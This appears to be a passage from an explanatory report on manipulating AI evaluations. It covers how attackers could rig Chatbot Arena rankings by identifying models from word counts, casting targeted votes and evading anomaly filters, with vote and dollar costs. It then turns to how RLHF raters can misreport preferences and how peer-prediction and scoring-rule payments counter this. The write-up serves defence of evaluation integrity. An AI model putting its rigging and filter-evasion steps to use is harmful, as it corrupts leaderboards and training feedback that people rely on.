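Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so an attacker must first work out which model wrote which reply. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports doing this with more than 95% accuracy for most models, using little more than counts of the words in replies to selected prompts. In attacks simulated with past votes, moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, but the attacker had to send many more prompts because the target model seldom came up. Moving the second-ranked model to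 first took 696 votes and about 45,000 prompts.

An attacker can also help a target model by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Arena fits all the models' Bradley-Terry scores together, so a vote against a rival can improve the target's position. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that a few hundred of these votes could improve a model's rank.

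Close rankings are especially fragile. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, analysed 57,477 Arena votes and found that reversing three well-chosen ones changed the top model. An outsider can't reverse old votes, but adding nine new ones also changed the top model. Up to 30 random changes barely affected the overall ranking. Across several datasets, putting the new top model ahead by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average. A reader who ignores differences within that margin is therefore much harder to fool.

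Arena can't stop a determined attacker, but it can make an attack expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, mostly for building the program that recognises the target model. Logins and limits on each account force the attacker to acquire more accounts. If the site also rejects repeated prompts, the attacker has to prepare a new one each time, at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. That would deter most gamblers, but not a developer whose model leaves a hidden mark in its text, because that developer can recognise the model's replies to any prompt.

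Arena can also look for users who vote unlike everybody else. An attacker can evade this check by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target model isn't in the comparison. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose anyone who used them to decide how to vote, but it would also mislead honest readers. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes for unlikely winners, and it reduced the effect of rigging but didn't eliminate it. Such a filter would also discard the vote of someone who correctly noticed a famous model's mistake.

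In January 2025, Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. Zhao and colleagues had already got 100 automated queries past the site's bot checks in October 2024, voting only for ties to avoid affecting the results. Castle points out that the published studies don't show what an attack would cost against today's defences. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. Models with few votes are generally the easiest to move up or down, so new entries are probably the most vulnerable to manipulation.

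### Exaggerating to influence a shared model

Some raters care more about what the trained model will be like than about their pay. In Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a simple example shows how such a rater can gain by lying. In terms of the billing company, suppose one reviewer cares only about short code and another only about comments. The company trains its system to write in whichever style has the higher total value to them:

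| | Value to the reviewer who likes short code | Value to the reviewer who likes comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Style B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both reviewers are honest, the company chooses style A. The first reviewer can pretend to dislike comments by always rejecting the better-commented of two equally short patches. If this makes the reviewer seem to dislike comments as much as they like short code, style A's apparent value to them falls from 0.50 to 0. Style A's total for the two reviewers is then 0.50, so the company chooses style B. The first reviewer gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.50.

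Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under some existing training methods, and that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. With k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, measured by the raters' average satisfaction, so with ten raters it can achieve as little as a tenth of the possible satisfaction. The proof uses the classic voting theorem that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

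One proposed compromise uses the median. Suppose three reviewers want 10, 20 and 30 lines of comments in a patch. The average is 20, but the third reviewer can raise it to 30 by asking for 60. The median is 20 in both cases. The method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an output, takes the median for each feature, and then trains cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates.

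Raters still have a small incentive to lie because the estimates are imperfect. The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The limit on lost quality has two parts, roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first part, but each rater then has to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing.

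The guarantees also assume that training can change each feature without affecting the others. This is doubtful for language models, since a shorter answer usually contains less detail. The median also ignores how strongly people feel, so a reviewer who really needs 60 lines of comments has no more influence than one who is pretending. The paper offers proofs rather than experiments, and it doesn't estimate how often raters behave strategically.

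### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction is a way to pay raters without knowing the right answer and without punishing those who honestly disagree with the majority. The company uses each rater's choice to forecast what another rater will choose, then pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) explain in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that this works with any proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score to an honest forecast.

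Suppose the company knows from experience that when one rater prefers B, another chooses A 65% of the time, and when one prefers A, another chooses A 80% of the time. It pays 10 cents × (1 − squared error). A rater who prefers B and reports it is credited with forecasting a 65% chance that the other rater chooses A. The expected squared error is 0.2275, so the rater earns about 7.7 cents on average. Falsely reporting A changes the forecast to 80%, which raises the expected error to 0.25 and lowers the pay to 7.5 cents. Honesty now earns this rater about 0.2 cents more than lying, whereas under simple matching it earned 3 cents less. But 0.2 cents is a very small reward for reading two patches, so the company would have to raise the 10-cent rate considerably.

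The calculation also assumes that the other raters are honest. If everybody chooses A without reading anything, each has an 80% forecast of an event that always happens, so the error is only 0.04 and the pay is 9.6 cents. An honest rater earns at most 8.4 cents. Kong and Schoenebeck adjust the payments so that, with two possible answers, raters earn more when all are honest than in any other equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which no rater can gain by changing only their own behaviour. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to pairwise comparisons. Under its method, raters earn at least as much when all are honest as in any other equilibrium where they all use the same strategy.

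Raters who coordinate are harder to deal with. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives an example in which a group gains on average by agreeing on false reports before its members have formed their own judgements. Once the members have formed those judgements, the plan no longer benefits every member.

A company could stop raters from agreeing without effort by checking some ratings against the truth, but then it may not need peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared several peer-prediction schemes with a simpler one that paid raters according to random checks and ignored what other raters said. The simpler scheme never needed more checks than the peer-prediction schemes. Without checks, peer prediction can reward raters for a shared mistake, because a reviewer's preference for tidy patches helps predict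 what other reviewers will choose.

### Paying for forecasts that come true

The company could instead ask each reviewer how likely patch A is to produce fewer wrong invoices than patch B, and pay according to the squared error once the bills are in. If the reviewer believes the chance is p but states q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second part of the expected error is zero only if the reviewer reports their true belief. A reviewer whose true belief is 0.7 but who claims certainty raises their expected error from 0.21 to 0.30. Other reviewers' opinions don't affect the pay, so a reviewer who spots a rounding error that everyone else misses can earn more by reporting it.

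Paying reviewers according to their squared error also rewards effort. Suppose a reviewer who hasn't read the patches would say 0.5, and careful reading would make them 90% sure. Reading lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.09, which is worth 16% of the stake. If reading takes three minutes and the reviewer's time is worth $10 an hour, reading costs them $0.50, so the stake has to be a little over $3 to make it worthwhile.

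The company can't calculate a reviewer's pay for six months. By then the reviewer may have left, and a distant payment is a weak reason to read carefully today. The company can shorten the wait by mixing in settled cases, which are older pairs of patches whose six months of bills have already arrived. It picks them at random, doesn't tell reviewers which they are, and pays for those forecasts immediately. If one pair in ten is a settled case and only those count toward pay, the stake on each has to be ten times as high, or about $31, to give the same average incentive. A reviewer's pay then depends more on luck, especially over a few comparisons.

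Reviewers must not be able to recognise the old patches or look up what happened to them, and the old patches must resemble the new ones. If a new AI system makes mistakes that its predecessors never made, reviewers can be paid well for their work on the old patches while missing those mistakes in the new ones. The company therefore still has to follow a random sample of new patches for the full six months, as in any audit, but it can pay its reviewers in the meantime.
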